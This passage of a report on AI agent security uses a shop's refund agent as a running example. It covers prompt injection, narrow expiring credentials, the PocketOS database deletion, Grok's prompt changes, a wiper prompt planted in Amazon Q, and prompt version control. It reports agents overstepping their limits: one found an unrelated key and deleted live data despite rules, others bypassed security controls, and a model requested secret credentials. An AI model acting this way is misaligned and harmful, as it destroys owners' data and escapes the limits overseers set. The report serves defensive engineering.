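The refund agent also serves two parties. The shop gives it a credential that can move money, and customers send it text. If a customer uses an attachment to get the agent to refund somebody else's order, the agent, like the compiler, has used one party's authority for the other's purpose.

Tymshare's engineers could tell the customer's file name from the compiler's own in the code, because the two arrived in different places. A language model has no such separation between the shop's instructions and the customer's attachment, and no reliable record shows which sentence led to a tool call. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article argues that engineers can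 fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make attacks rarer and less damaging. They should assume that an attacker whose text reaches the model can use every tool the model has. If the organisation can't accept that risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A customer of the shop may see their own orders and request a refund, but may not issue one. An agent that has read a customer's message should therefore be able only to look up that customer's orders and file a refund request.

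Taken literally, the rule would stop the agent from issuing refunds. The shop could still automate most refunds by having ordinary software make the payment. That software would read no free text. It would check that the order exists, that it arrived within the last 30 days, that the refund is no more than the customer paid, and that the money is going back to the original card. An attacker whose injection succeeded could then get only a refund that met the shop's rules. A customer could still lie about the cracked kettle, but that risk existed before the shop had an agent.

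### What makes a credential narrow

An agent needs its own identity before anyone can sensibly limit its access. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, agents in many organisations run on shared credentials or inherited permissions. If the refund agent uses the manager's login, it can do whatever the manager can, including run the payroll. The shop also can't cancel the agent's access without locking out the manager, or tell from its records which of them did what.

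Spruce Systems (2026), a vendor commenting on US plans for agent identity, recommends separating a lasting identity from permissions that cover one task or session. The refund agent would keep the same name for years but receive new permissions every hour. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists existing standards that could support this. SPIFFE, for example, gives a running program an identity it can prove cryptographically, and OAuth governs the tokens that authorise access. The paper is a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draft released for comment, so it is not yet official advice on how to combine these standards.

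A token can limit the routes an agent may use and the parameters it may send. A route is an address on a server for one kind of operation, such as issuing refunds. Parameters are the values in a request, such as the order number, amount and card. If a token limits an agent to the refund route but doesn't limit the parameters, the agent can't delete a customer, but it could still refund £9,000 to a stranger.

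The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* shows why limits on whole types of action are often too coarse. In its scripted day, a personal assistant took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and seven went beyond the user's goals. Only unnecessary actions involved private data, so removing that permission would not have blocked any necessary work. Both necessary and unnecessary actions involved spending, sending and deleting, so removing any of those permissions would have stopped the agent from finishing its work. Separating those actions would have required a limit on the amount, the recipient or the item.

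Tokens should also expire quickly, so that a thief who finds a one-hour token a week later cannot use it. Expiry also helps when cancellation is slow. Some servers verify a token's signature without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid, so a cancelled token may keep working on those servers until it expires.

For the same reason, the server should check the agent's authority at every request, not only when the agent starts. Saltzer and Schroeder call this complete mediation, and advise being sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An agent may run for hours, and in that time the shop might freeze a customer's account or withdraw a permission. In the cyber agencies' customer-support example, the attacker exploits remembered permissions.

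Finally, the agent should not be able to read its own keys, or anyone else's. The harness can hold the token and attach it to a request after the model has produced the tool call, so the token never enters the context. This is fairly easy for a refund agent with a fixed set of tools, but harder for a coding agent that runs commands on a programmer's computer and can open any file the programmer can, including old scripts and settings with keys in them. Other software has this problem too, and NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines in September on keeping tokens away from attackers. But an agent may also look for a key on its own, and if it finds one, the limits on the token it was given no longer matter.

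### The refund agent's worst hour

Suppose the shop's payment company issues the agent a token that allows refunds of up to £50 each, no more than 100 refunds an hour, and expires after an hour. The most the agent can pay out wrongly is:

£50 × 100 × 1 = £5,000

Human approval does not cap the size of a loss. A good supervisor reduces losses on average, but a bad request that they approve by mistake could be for any amount.

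The shop can also easily test the cap by requesting a £51 refund and seeing whether the payment company rejects it. It should repeat the test now and then.

Small changes in the set-up have a large effect on the total:

| What the shop gives the agent | Most the agent could pay out wrongly |
|---|---|
| One token: £50 a refund, 20 refunds an hour, one hour | £1,000 |
| One token: £50 a refund, 100 refunds an hour, one hour | £5,000 |
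| Ten copies of the agent, each with its own £5,000 token | £50,000 |
| A £5,000 token that the harness renews every hour for a day | £120,000 |
| A refund token with no caps | whatever the payment company lets the shop refund |
| A database administrator's key | no calculable limit |

Automatic renewal is the easiest of these to overlook. If the harness fetches a new one-hour token every hour without any check, the agent in effect has permanent access. The hourly cap should also apply to all copies of the agent combined, because otherwise starting more copies raises the total limit.

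The shop can choose a cap from its own records. In the earlier example, it made 90 refunds a day of under £50 each, or about 11 an hour over an eight-hour day. A cap of 20 an hour would rarely block legitimate refunds. For a larger refund, the supervisor's approval could release a separate token that works once, for that order and amount.

No similar calculation is possible for the database administrator's key. The agent needs to look up one customer's orders, but the key lets it read every customer's address, alter any order and delete whole tables. It may also let the agent create logins that still work after the shop cancels the key. The damage would depend on how many customers the shop has, whether its backups work and what an attacker does with the addresses, which can't be recovered once leaked. A safer design gives the agent a lookup tool that returns orders only for the customer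 whose identity the shop's software has verified in that conversation.

The £5,000 is only the direct loss and excludes staff time and angry customers. The cap also does not make any individual refund more likely to be right. An attacker who discovers the cap can ask for £49, and an agent that misreads the returns policy can issue wrong refunds all day without reaching it. Stopping these refunds requires the fixed checks described above or review by a person.

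### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in April 2026 shows the damage a broad key can allow when it is in the wrong place. An agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long statement the next day.

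According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the company's rehearsal environment, when it found that a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. It looked for a key and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production volume and the backups stored inside it in nine seconds.

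Crane says that both Cursor's system prompt and the project's own rules instructed the agent not to take such actions, and concludes that such prompts are advisory and do not enforce anything. The "confession" in the title is text the agent generated afterwards when Crane asked for an explanation, so it deserves the same caution as the Replit agent's claim to have panicked.

News reports differ on whose token the agent used, but the two companies' statements indicate that it belonged to PocketOS and that nobody had issued it to the agent for this work. Crane describes creating the token to add and remove custom domains (web addresses) for PocketOS's services. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, with access to everything in the account.

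The companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it has full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, down to one environment within the project, as well as a more detailed system for outside apps. But Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave too much access.

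Both seem to be partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes for a company's own use limit where a key works, while Crane needed a limit on what the key could do. A staging token presumably would not have worked on the production volume. But custom domains usually belong to a live service, so Crane may have needed a production token, which might still have been able to delete the volume.

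A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, as would keeping the token somewhere the agent could not read. Human approval might also have worked, but the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so an approver would have needed a preview showing that it was the live database.

The data was later recovered, which some retellings leave out. When Crane wrote, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and Crane had spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says that the customer got everything back. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and the deletion had only made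 the backups look unavailable.

PocketOS had little reason to expect that deleting a volume through Railway's API would be immediate and permanent. Another Railway customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee replied that API deletions worked this way. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through Railway's website. Railway has since extended it to the API, a change that Railway (2026) attributes directly to the PocketOS incident.

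The delay is a useful safeguard because it works even if someone chooses the wrong token. But it only protects a volume from deletion, and an agent with an administrator's key can also delete the records inside a database without deleting the volume. A reply to another customer in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* describes this as a very different case from the PocketOS one. The shop would still need its own backups that the agent can't access.

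### How often agents exceed their authority

PocketOS is one incident, so it can't show how often agents do things that nobody authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The researchers, from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instructions. They rebuilt each case as a task in a simulated environment and created 242 variations, giving 286 tasks in ten fields, including finance, travel and healthcare.

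Each task has an "authorisation contract", which consists of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that the instruction does not authorise. A run counts as out of authorisation if the agent takes at least one action on the list, even if no harm follows. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the correct fix, but exceeds its authority by also posting the user's sensitive code on the forum.

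The researchers ran four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) in three harnesses, with reasoning effort set either low or high. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and harness. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Success at the task made almost no difference either, as 19.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised action.

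In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut (23.5% of runs), than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). An organisation that limits credentials only where it expects an attack would miss many cases of overstepping.

The 19.2% comes from tasks based on cases in which an agent had already gone wrong, and each task puts some pressure on the agent to do so again, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday work. But Zhang and colleagues counted only the actions on their lists, so they would have missed other kinds of overreach. A language model judged the runs and agreed with a human on 97 of the 100 the human checked.

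The study also doesn't measure what narrow credentials achieve, because the researchers deliberately left every forbidden action technically possible. Its examples suggest where such credentials would help. A token that could read the forum but not post to it would have kept the code private. In another run, Gemini 3.8 Flash left its workspace while looking for a sales target and opened a private finance file, which ordinary file permissions could have prevented. But in a third example, a user asks the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and it might also send unreleased recordings and guest lists. The AI agent needs permission to send something to that person, so only a limit on the content would help.

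Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. Asking may not be the cause, and the simulated user was unusually helpful, always available and scripted to refuse anything outside the contract. Asking also burdens the user, but *DelegationBench* (2026) notes that it measures only overreach, so an agent that pestered its user about everything would get an excellent score.

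The delegation failures collected in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) include 498 instances of agents acting outside the intended scope of a task and 81 of agents asking for permission or input unnecessarily. They also include 88 in which an agent bypassed or disabled a security control to continue. Those 88 suggest a risk with narrow credentials, since an agent that is refused access may look for another way to get it, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for a key.

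### Access that nobody can list in advance

The refund agent's access is easy to limit because the shop knows what refunds involve. A general-purpose assistant might have to find out why the courier's bill doubled in November, and nobody can say beforehand which records it will need. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable when it is deployed. If the shop grants too little access, the assistant can't finish the task. Staff will probably then widen its access until the complaints stop, and few will remember to narrow it again.

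The usual reply is to grant access task by task. Kurtz and Krawiecka define just-in-time provisioning as granting access when a specific task needs it and revoking it automatically when the task ends. The aim is zero standing privilege, where an agent with no current task has no access at all. With the courier's bill, it might go like this:

1. The manager asks the question. The assistant starts with no access to the shop's records.
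2. It requests the courier's invoices. Software that issues credentials, often called a broker, compares the request with the manager's question and grants a token to read those invoices for 15 minutes.
3. The invoices show that many parcels went out twice. The assistant requests the orders for those parcels, and the broker grants read access to those orders only.
4. The assistant asks to email the courier. This would send information outside the shop, so the broker refers the request to the manager.
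5. The manager gets an answer, and the broker cancels whatever access remains.

Granting access task by task moves the difficult judgement to the broker without making it easier. Nobody had to predict in step 1 that the assistant would need the orders, but a person or program still had to decide on each request, and the evidence on approval gives little reason to expect those decisions to be good.

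Narrow credentials do reduce the harm from a bad judgement. If the broker wrongly lets the assistant read some orders for 15 minutes, the shop has a smaller problem than if the assistant can always read all of them. The broker also decides on a type of access rather than on every command, so it should have fewer decisions to make and more time for each.

An injection could still lead the assistant to ask for the wrong thing. If an invoice contains a planted instruction to fetch the shop's bank details, the assistant may request them and give a plausible reason. The broker should compare each request with the manager's question and, like Anthropic's classifier, ignore the assistant's explanation. It also needs to check each request against what it has already granted, because a staff rota and a list of home addresses are each fairly ordinary but together show whose house is empty and when.

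Some permissions should be unavailable for every task. Investigating a courier's bill never requires permission to delete backups, issue new credentials or change the broker's rules. The shop can permanently exclude these permissions without predicting what else the work will require. If it occasionally needs to delete a backup, it can apply another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles and require two people with separate keys, as banks do with safe-deposit boxes.

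A fixed list of permissions won't suit every agent, as the objection says, but that doesn't justify giving an agent access to everything. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and thought a design that broke one needed careful review. A general-purpose agent with broad standing access would be a good candidate for such a review.

### How to measure what scoping is worth

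The £5,000 limit follows from arithmetic, provided the payment company enforces it. How much narrow credentials reduce harm in practice, and whether they do more than approval, is a question for an experiment. The 286 tasks would be a good starting point because each can be completed without any forbidden action. Researchers could assign runs at random to four groups:

| | No approval gate | Approval gate |
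|---|---|---|
| **Broad credential** | neither control | approval alone |
| **Narrow credential** | scoping alone | both controls |

Whoever sets the narrow credentials should see the user's instruction but not the list of forbidden actions. Otherwise the credentials would fit the test perfectly, and the result would overstate how well narrow credentials work. The approvers should be people who review a realistic number of requests.

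If scoping halved the overreach rate from 19.2% to 9.6%, about 206 independent runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The benchmark has enough tasks for that, but many are variations on the same 44 cases and so aren't fully independent, which means a careful study would need more.

Narrow credentials may reduce the severity of overreach more than its frequency, so the researchers should grade how serious unauthorised actions are as well as count them. They should also record how many legitimate tasks failed for lack of access, and how often someone had to grant more. In some runs, they could leave a more powerful key in a nearby file, as happened at PocketOS, and count how many agents use it.

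If scoping alone prevented nearly as much serious harm as both controls together, the shop could drop most of its approval requests and put that effort into its tokens. If most of the remaining harm came from actions within the narrow credential's proper scope, such as £40 refunds to customers who weren't owed them, tighter tokens would help little, and the shop would do better to improve its refund rules and its supervisor's screen.

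## Whether a changed prompt should be treated as a changed system

The £50 cap on the refund agent's token stays in place whatever the agent reads. Below that cap, which refunds the agent issues depends largely on text that a member of staff may be able to rewrite in a minute. If someone at the kitchen shop rewords the returns policy in April, the March test results are out of date, and so is any risk rating that relied on them.

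Not every corrected typo in a prompt needs a full reassessment. How much checking an edit needs depends on how much small edits change what agents do, which researchers have measured.

### What steers an agent besides its code

The model reads much more than the system prompt. It reads a description of what each tool does and when to use it. It may also read memory, meaning notes saved from earlier sessions, and instruction files, which explain how to do particular jobs. *Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes how users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, combine a personality file, a file of rules and any of more than 10,000 skills written by other people. No single author checks the whole combination.

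Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like documentation. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) offered models two identical tools, but added a sentence to one tool's description saying it was the most effective and should be used whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. The effect would probably be smaller if one tool clearly suited the job better. Still, if the company that supplies a shop's refund tool made a similar edit, the shop's agent might start giving refunds where it would otherwise have offered replacements.

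The model can also change while all the text stays the same. If the shop requests its model by a general name rather than a dated version, the provider may switch that name to a newer version, and nothing in the shop's files will record the change. A provider can also withdraw a model, which forces customers to switch. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, tested ten models on simulated public-service records, but their provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 before the last round, so they used Sonnet 4.5 instead. In that round, Sonnet 4.5 worked on an outstanding problem in the records in 87% of runs, while the other nine models together did so in 3.1%. In 35% of runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. The prompt in the last round was new as well, but it hardly changed the other nine models' behaviour.

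A model can improve overall and still get worse at some tasks. *Alteron* (2026) compared successive versions of a text classifier, a much simpler system than an agent. In 81 comparisons it flagged 16 cases where behaviour had become worse, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Some of the cases came from versions that were more accurate overall.

### How much a small edit changes

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools that could open sensitive records, then had a user try to talk each model into misusing the tools. They ran every scenario with three versions of the system prompt: one with a reminder at the end to check that each action was authorised, one with encouragement at the end to call tools proactively, and one with neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 95% of runs with the reminder, 80% with neither and 74% with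 the encouragement. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 73%, 31% and 16%.

Much of this variation came from how often a model used tools, since a model that calls no tools cannot make a forbidden call. Unexpectedly, DeepSeek V3.2 made fewer calls when the prompt's ending encouraged it to call tools, and its safe rate rose from 21% to 50%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why. Someone who added that ending to make the agent more active would have needed a test to discover that it did the opposite.

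Adding one sentence to a system prompt can sharply change which actions a model chooses. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) showed 17 models a record of three harmful actions and asked them to choose the next action from two safe and two harmful ones. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose a harmful action in 100 scenarios. After Rodríguez Salgado added a sentence requiring behaviour consistent with the earlier strategy, they chose one in 96% and 98% of scenarios, respectively. These were multiple-choice questions with the models' reasoning switched off, so the rates may not apply to a working agent. But a well-meaning manager might write that sentence. In OpenAI's GPT-5 line and among Anthropic's models, the smallest models barely reacted to it while the flagships changed their choices almost completely, so using a more capable model won't necessarily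 solve the problem.

Rewording that keeps the meaning seems to matter much less. When *ManagerBench* (2025) paraphrased the business goals in its scenarios, one model's harm score moved by 5 points and the other three models' scores moved by less than 0.2. Kozachek and Srivastava found that telling an agent to "have a look at the files and see what needs doing" produced almost the same behaviour as leaving it free to choose what to do, whereas an explicit task raised the share of runs that produced something from 18.7% to 86.0%. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) switched a model between calling a tool and answering in text by changing one verb, but the two verbs, "write" and "discuss", mean different things.

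Lin and Liu tested an agent that scores how well a candidate fits a job, from 1 to 5. Adding an irrelevant job category to a shared rules file raised the average score from 2.72 to 2.89 (95% interval for the rise 0.03 to 0.31), even though the scoring instructions had not changed. Adding 200 lines about judging recipes had no detectable effect, and neither did changing the headings. The evidence is modest, because none of the agent's recommendations changed and the test covered only 12 job descriptions. Still, it is a reason to test the whole agent after an edit, rather than only the part someone meant to change.

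The shop should therefore treat an edited prompt as an untested system, but the amount of testing can vary. A spelling correction needs only an automatic rerun of the standard tests. A new sentence about money, however short, needs a reviewer as well.

### Three changes to Grok

The best-documented prompt failures involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also replies to posts on the social network X. Grok published text rather than moving money, but its faulty posts reached the public without anyone approving them first.

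In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". eWeek reports that, according to Babuschkin, code reviewers missed it. Babuschkin did not say when the change took effect, but said xAI reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. He also said the system was working as it should because the prompts were open, which is a generous view of xAI's process because users caught the change only after its release.

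On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompts. It did not name the person. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem lasted a few hours and that xAI did not explain how the person had obtained such access. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that the company restored the previous version. xAI then began publishing its prompts on GitHub, promised checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring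 team.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. on 7 July reactivated old, discarded instructions. Under those instructions, Grok was to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The statement names no employee, so anyone who could change that code could have caused this, and they may not have thought of it as editing a prompt. xAI afterwards removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

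According to the part of the statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI's engineers looked for the cause by running "multiple ablations", which means removing parts of the text to see what changes. A saved copy of everything the model read before and after 11 p.m. would have identified the added lines immediately, but not which of them caused the problem. An earlier edit may also have contributed. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that over the 4 July weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. When two edits are made a few days apart, an organisation needs to know which version produced each reply to separate their effects.

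Each incident got past a different safeguard. Reviewers missed the February edit, someone bypassed review in May, and a code update introduced the instructions in July. Publishing the prompts, xAI's main remedy in May, didn't prevent the July failure. A public file also omits any text that other software adds when it assembles the full prompt.

### An outsider's prompt in Amazon Q

The Grok changes came from inside xAI, as far as its statements show. In the Amazon Q case, an outsider added a prompt to a coding agent that Amazon then released. Programmers can add the agent, Amazon Q Developer, to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that the prompt told the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. The hacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose poor security.

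SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) dates the hacker's first submission to 13 July 2025 and the release to 17 July. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times in total, though not all of those installations would have had that version. Amazon Web Services' *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the failure to a GitHub token with too much access, held by the software that built the extension. The hacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process included that code automatically.

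Luckily for AWS, the hacker's code contained a syntax error and did not run, so AWS found no damage to customers. It revoked the token, removed the code and replaced version 1.84.0 with 1.85.0. It published its bulletin on 23 July, six days after releasing version 1.84.0. A token with narrower permissions would have kept the hacker out. A rule that a second person must approve the exact text of everything in a release might have done so too. An organisation that protects its program code but releases prompts unread leaves the agent's instructions unprotected.

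### Changing the returns policy, step by step

Suppose the shop wants to accept returns for 45 days over Christmas instead of the usual 30. Prompt version control would handle the change like this:

1. **Proposal.** The manager submits the old and new wording side by side, with a reason and a list of what should and should not change. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) calls the resulting history a "prompt genealogy".
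2. **Second reviewer.** Someone other than the manager reads the full text that the model will receive, not just the edited line. The software refuses to release a version without this approval, so nobody can skip the step.
3. **Regression tests.** The shop reruns its standard cases on the new version, plus some new ones, such as a return on day 44 and another on day 46.
4. **Staged release.** A small share of conversations uses the new version first, and the supervisor approves every refund in that group.
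5. **Version identifier.** The harness writes a short code into each log entry, computed from the system prompt, tool descriptions, instruction files, settings and model version. A change to any of them produces a different code.
6. **Rollback.** If something goes wrong, one command restores all of those parts together.

Several proposals recommend parts of this. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) recommends enforceable review rules and logs that link each output to its exact prompt version. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) proposes access controls that let only authorised people edit prompts, and tools that highlight how each edit changes the model's responses. Most of this is ordinary practice for program code, and a team that already keeps its code in version control can keep its prompts there too.

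In the Christmas example, the proposal has to cover both the prompt and the fixed software that pays refunds. That software should check that an order is no more than 30 days old before it pays, so if only the prompt changes, the agent will promise refunds that the software will block.

Rollback also has limits. Restoring last week's prompt does not recover refunds the agent has already paid. If the agent saved a note to its memory that late returns are fine, the note will remain unless the shop restores the memory too. The provider may also have withdrawn the old model, as Kozachek and Srivastava found. The shop should test a replacement before the withdrawal date, while it can still compare the two models.

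### What the tests should check

A regression test reruns old cases to check whether what used to work still does. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tests built from the most important tasks and past failures, run whenever the model version, the prompt or the main documents change. The tests should look for broken rules rather than different wording. For example, they should check that the refund agent never sends money to a card that isn't on the order.

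*Self-Regression-Test* (2026) compared rule-based tests with exact-match tests on agents that revise their own skills. Agents checked against rules about behaviour passed 90.3% of hidden tests, which included reworded requests, compared with 71.0% for agents whose tests demanded an exact match. On a set of 600 edits, half of them harmful, the rule-based method missed 11% of the harmful edits (about 33) and wrongly rolled back 8% of the others (about 24).

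Old tests can also be wrong. When the same researchers deliberately recorded faulty behaviour as correct, the tests blocked 31% of proper fixes. A procedure for retiring outdated rules reduced that to 8%. The shop would have a simple version of this problem in December, when a test that requires the agent to refuse a return on day 31 would fail even though the agent was right to accept it.

An edit to a prompt can change an agent's behaviour without changing its average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures prompt robustness by dividing the success rate after rewording by the original rate, capped at 1. If an edit fixes ten conversations and breaks ten others, the ratio is still 1, even if one of the broken conversations is the £900 refund. Comparing results case by case would reveal the change. *AgentAssay* (2026) suggests also tracking a "behavioural fingerprint"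 of features such as how often an agent uses each tool and how many steps it takes. If the share of conversations that end in a refund jumps from 30% to 45% after an edit about tone, somebody should investigate.

### How many runs are enough

Agents vary from run to run, so one success per case proves little. If a fault appears in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

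1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the shop needs at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) runs, where p is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1%, that is 298.1, so the shop needs 299 runs.

| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With 20 runs, the shop would have an 18% chance of noticing a fault that occurs in 1% of runs. At 90 small refunds a day, that fault would cause nearly one bad refund a day. If all 299 runs succeed, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% on cases like the ones it tested, but it can't conclude much about gift returns if all 299 were about cracked kettles.

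Showing that a new prompt is worse than the old one takes more runs. If the old version fails 1% of the time and the new one 3%, the shop would need about 770 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual test. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 in model fees for roughly 17,500 short runs. At that rate, 299 runs would cost about $2. A longer task or a more expensive model would cost more, but the main expense is likely to be writing varied cases and deciding what counts as a failure.

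Simulated runs matter most to small organisations, which take longer to collect live cases. If the shop gives the new version 5% of its 100 refunds a day, it will take 60 days to reach 299. At the same share, a company with 100,000 refunds a day would take less than an hour and a half.

### The text that nobody reviewed

A serious objection to all of this is that version control covers the text people wrote, but the text the model sees grows as it works. By the twentieth turn, the context holds customers' messages, tool results and the agent's own earlier actions, none of which anyone has reviewed. Software that shortens a long context may also drop something important, such as the approval rule an agent lost before the OpenClaw inbox deletion. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* adds that an agent able to run code can rewrite its own prompt or build a tool that bypasses the supervised one.

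Rodríguez Salgado's experiment supports the objection. The sentence about consistency became dangerous only when combined with harmful earlier actions. When the earlier actions in the record were all safe, no model chose a harmful action in more than 8% of scenarios. GPT-5.5's rate stayed at 3% or less after one harmful action but reached 76% after two. A reviewer who saw the sentence without that history could have approved it, and a test suite in which every conversation began with safe actions would have passed it.

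Better tests can deal with part of this. The shop can start some test conversations in the middle, after the agent has already issued a wrong refund, and check whether it stops. But nobody can test every history, and the version identifier in the log will be the same whether a conversation went well or badly.

The stronger reply is that limits which must hold belong in software, where the context can't alter them. Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden tool calls. The models attempted those calls about as often as before, but the share of runs in which personal data leaked into a reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the user's request was manipulation, but still requested four secret credentials on the grounds that the access controls would determine whether it got them. The controls blocked the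 requests; without them, the model would have received the credentials. Cartagena publishes the enforcement software, which is a reason to replicate the result.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) compared safety instructions in the system prompt with checks during execution. The instructions raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points and lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.3, while the checks raised the same scores by 5.7 and 2.8. The checks did better for all six models. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that warnings in the prompt made most models safer, though unevenly, and concluded that they can't replace permission controls or monitoring. Reminders are still worth having, since they more than doubled GPT-5.2's safe rate in Cartagena and Teixeira's test, but they shouldn't be the only protection for the shop's money.

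Moving limits into software makes prompt review less critical but still necessary, because fixed rules can't specify everything the refund agent should do within its limits, such as when to offer a replacement or how to answer an angry customer. An unreviewed edit to the software that raises the cap from £50 to £500 would do more harm than most prompt edits, so prompts and software rules need the same change control. An assessor could close the gap in AIVSS's Self-Modification factor by asking whether an agent or an employee can change anything that steers the agent without a record and a test.

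### What would show that prompt review works

The Grok and Amazon cases show that unreviewed prompts can cause problems, but not that review would make those problems less frequent. xAI had reviewers in February and a review process in May. The research agenda *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) still lists the balance between the effort and benefits of managing prompts as a question to investigate.

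A cheap first experiment would be to plant harmful edits among real proposals, in a copy of the system that never reaches customers, and count how many the reviewers stop. Some should be obvious, like the February instruction to Grok, and others should look sensible, like the sentence about consistency. The same edits would also go through the automatic tests. If reviewers caught almost nothing that the tests missed, an organisation could use reviewers only for changes that involve money or personal data.

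Testing whether review prevents real incidents is harder. A company with many agents could randomly assign each proposed change either to the tests alone or to the tests plus a reviewer, then count incidents per change, using graders who don't know which changes were reviewed. Detecting a fall in the incident rate from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 changes in each group, so only a large company, or several pooling their records, could realistically run the trial. The trial should also measure how long each bad version stayed live, because version identifiers and rollback could shorten incidents without preventing any. Delays count against review, because if it takes a week, staff may start putting urgent instructions into memory or tool descriptions, where no reviewer will look.

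## What logs can and cannot do for oversight

A version identifier is only useful if a log records which version was running when each refund went out. Staff or software can read the log while the agent works to detect harm in progress. After an incident, staff can use it to reconstruct what happened and work out who or what was responsible for the harm. They can also use it to correct the agent's controls and risk rating.

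A log that nobody reads until a customer complains can still serve the last three purposes, but it can't help anyone detect harm in progress. Suppose a bad prompt edit causes the kitchen shop's agent to pay 90 refunds a day that it should have refused, averaging £30 each. If the shop audits the log every two weeks, it could lose £37,800 before it notices. An automatic hourly check for unusual refund totals could limit the loss to about £340.

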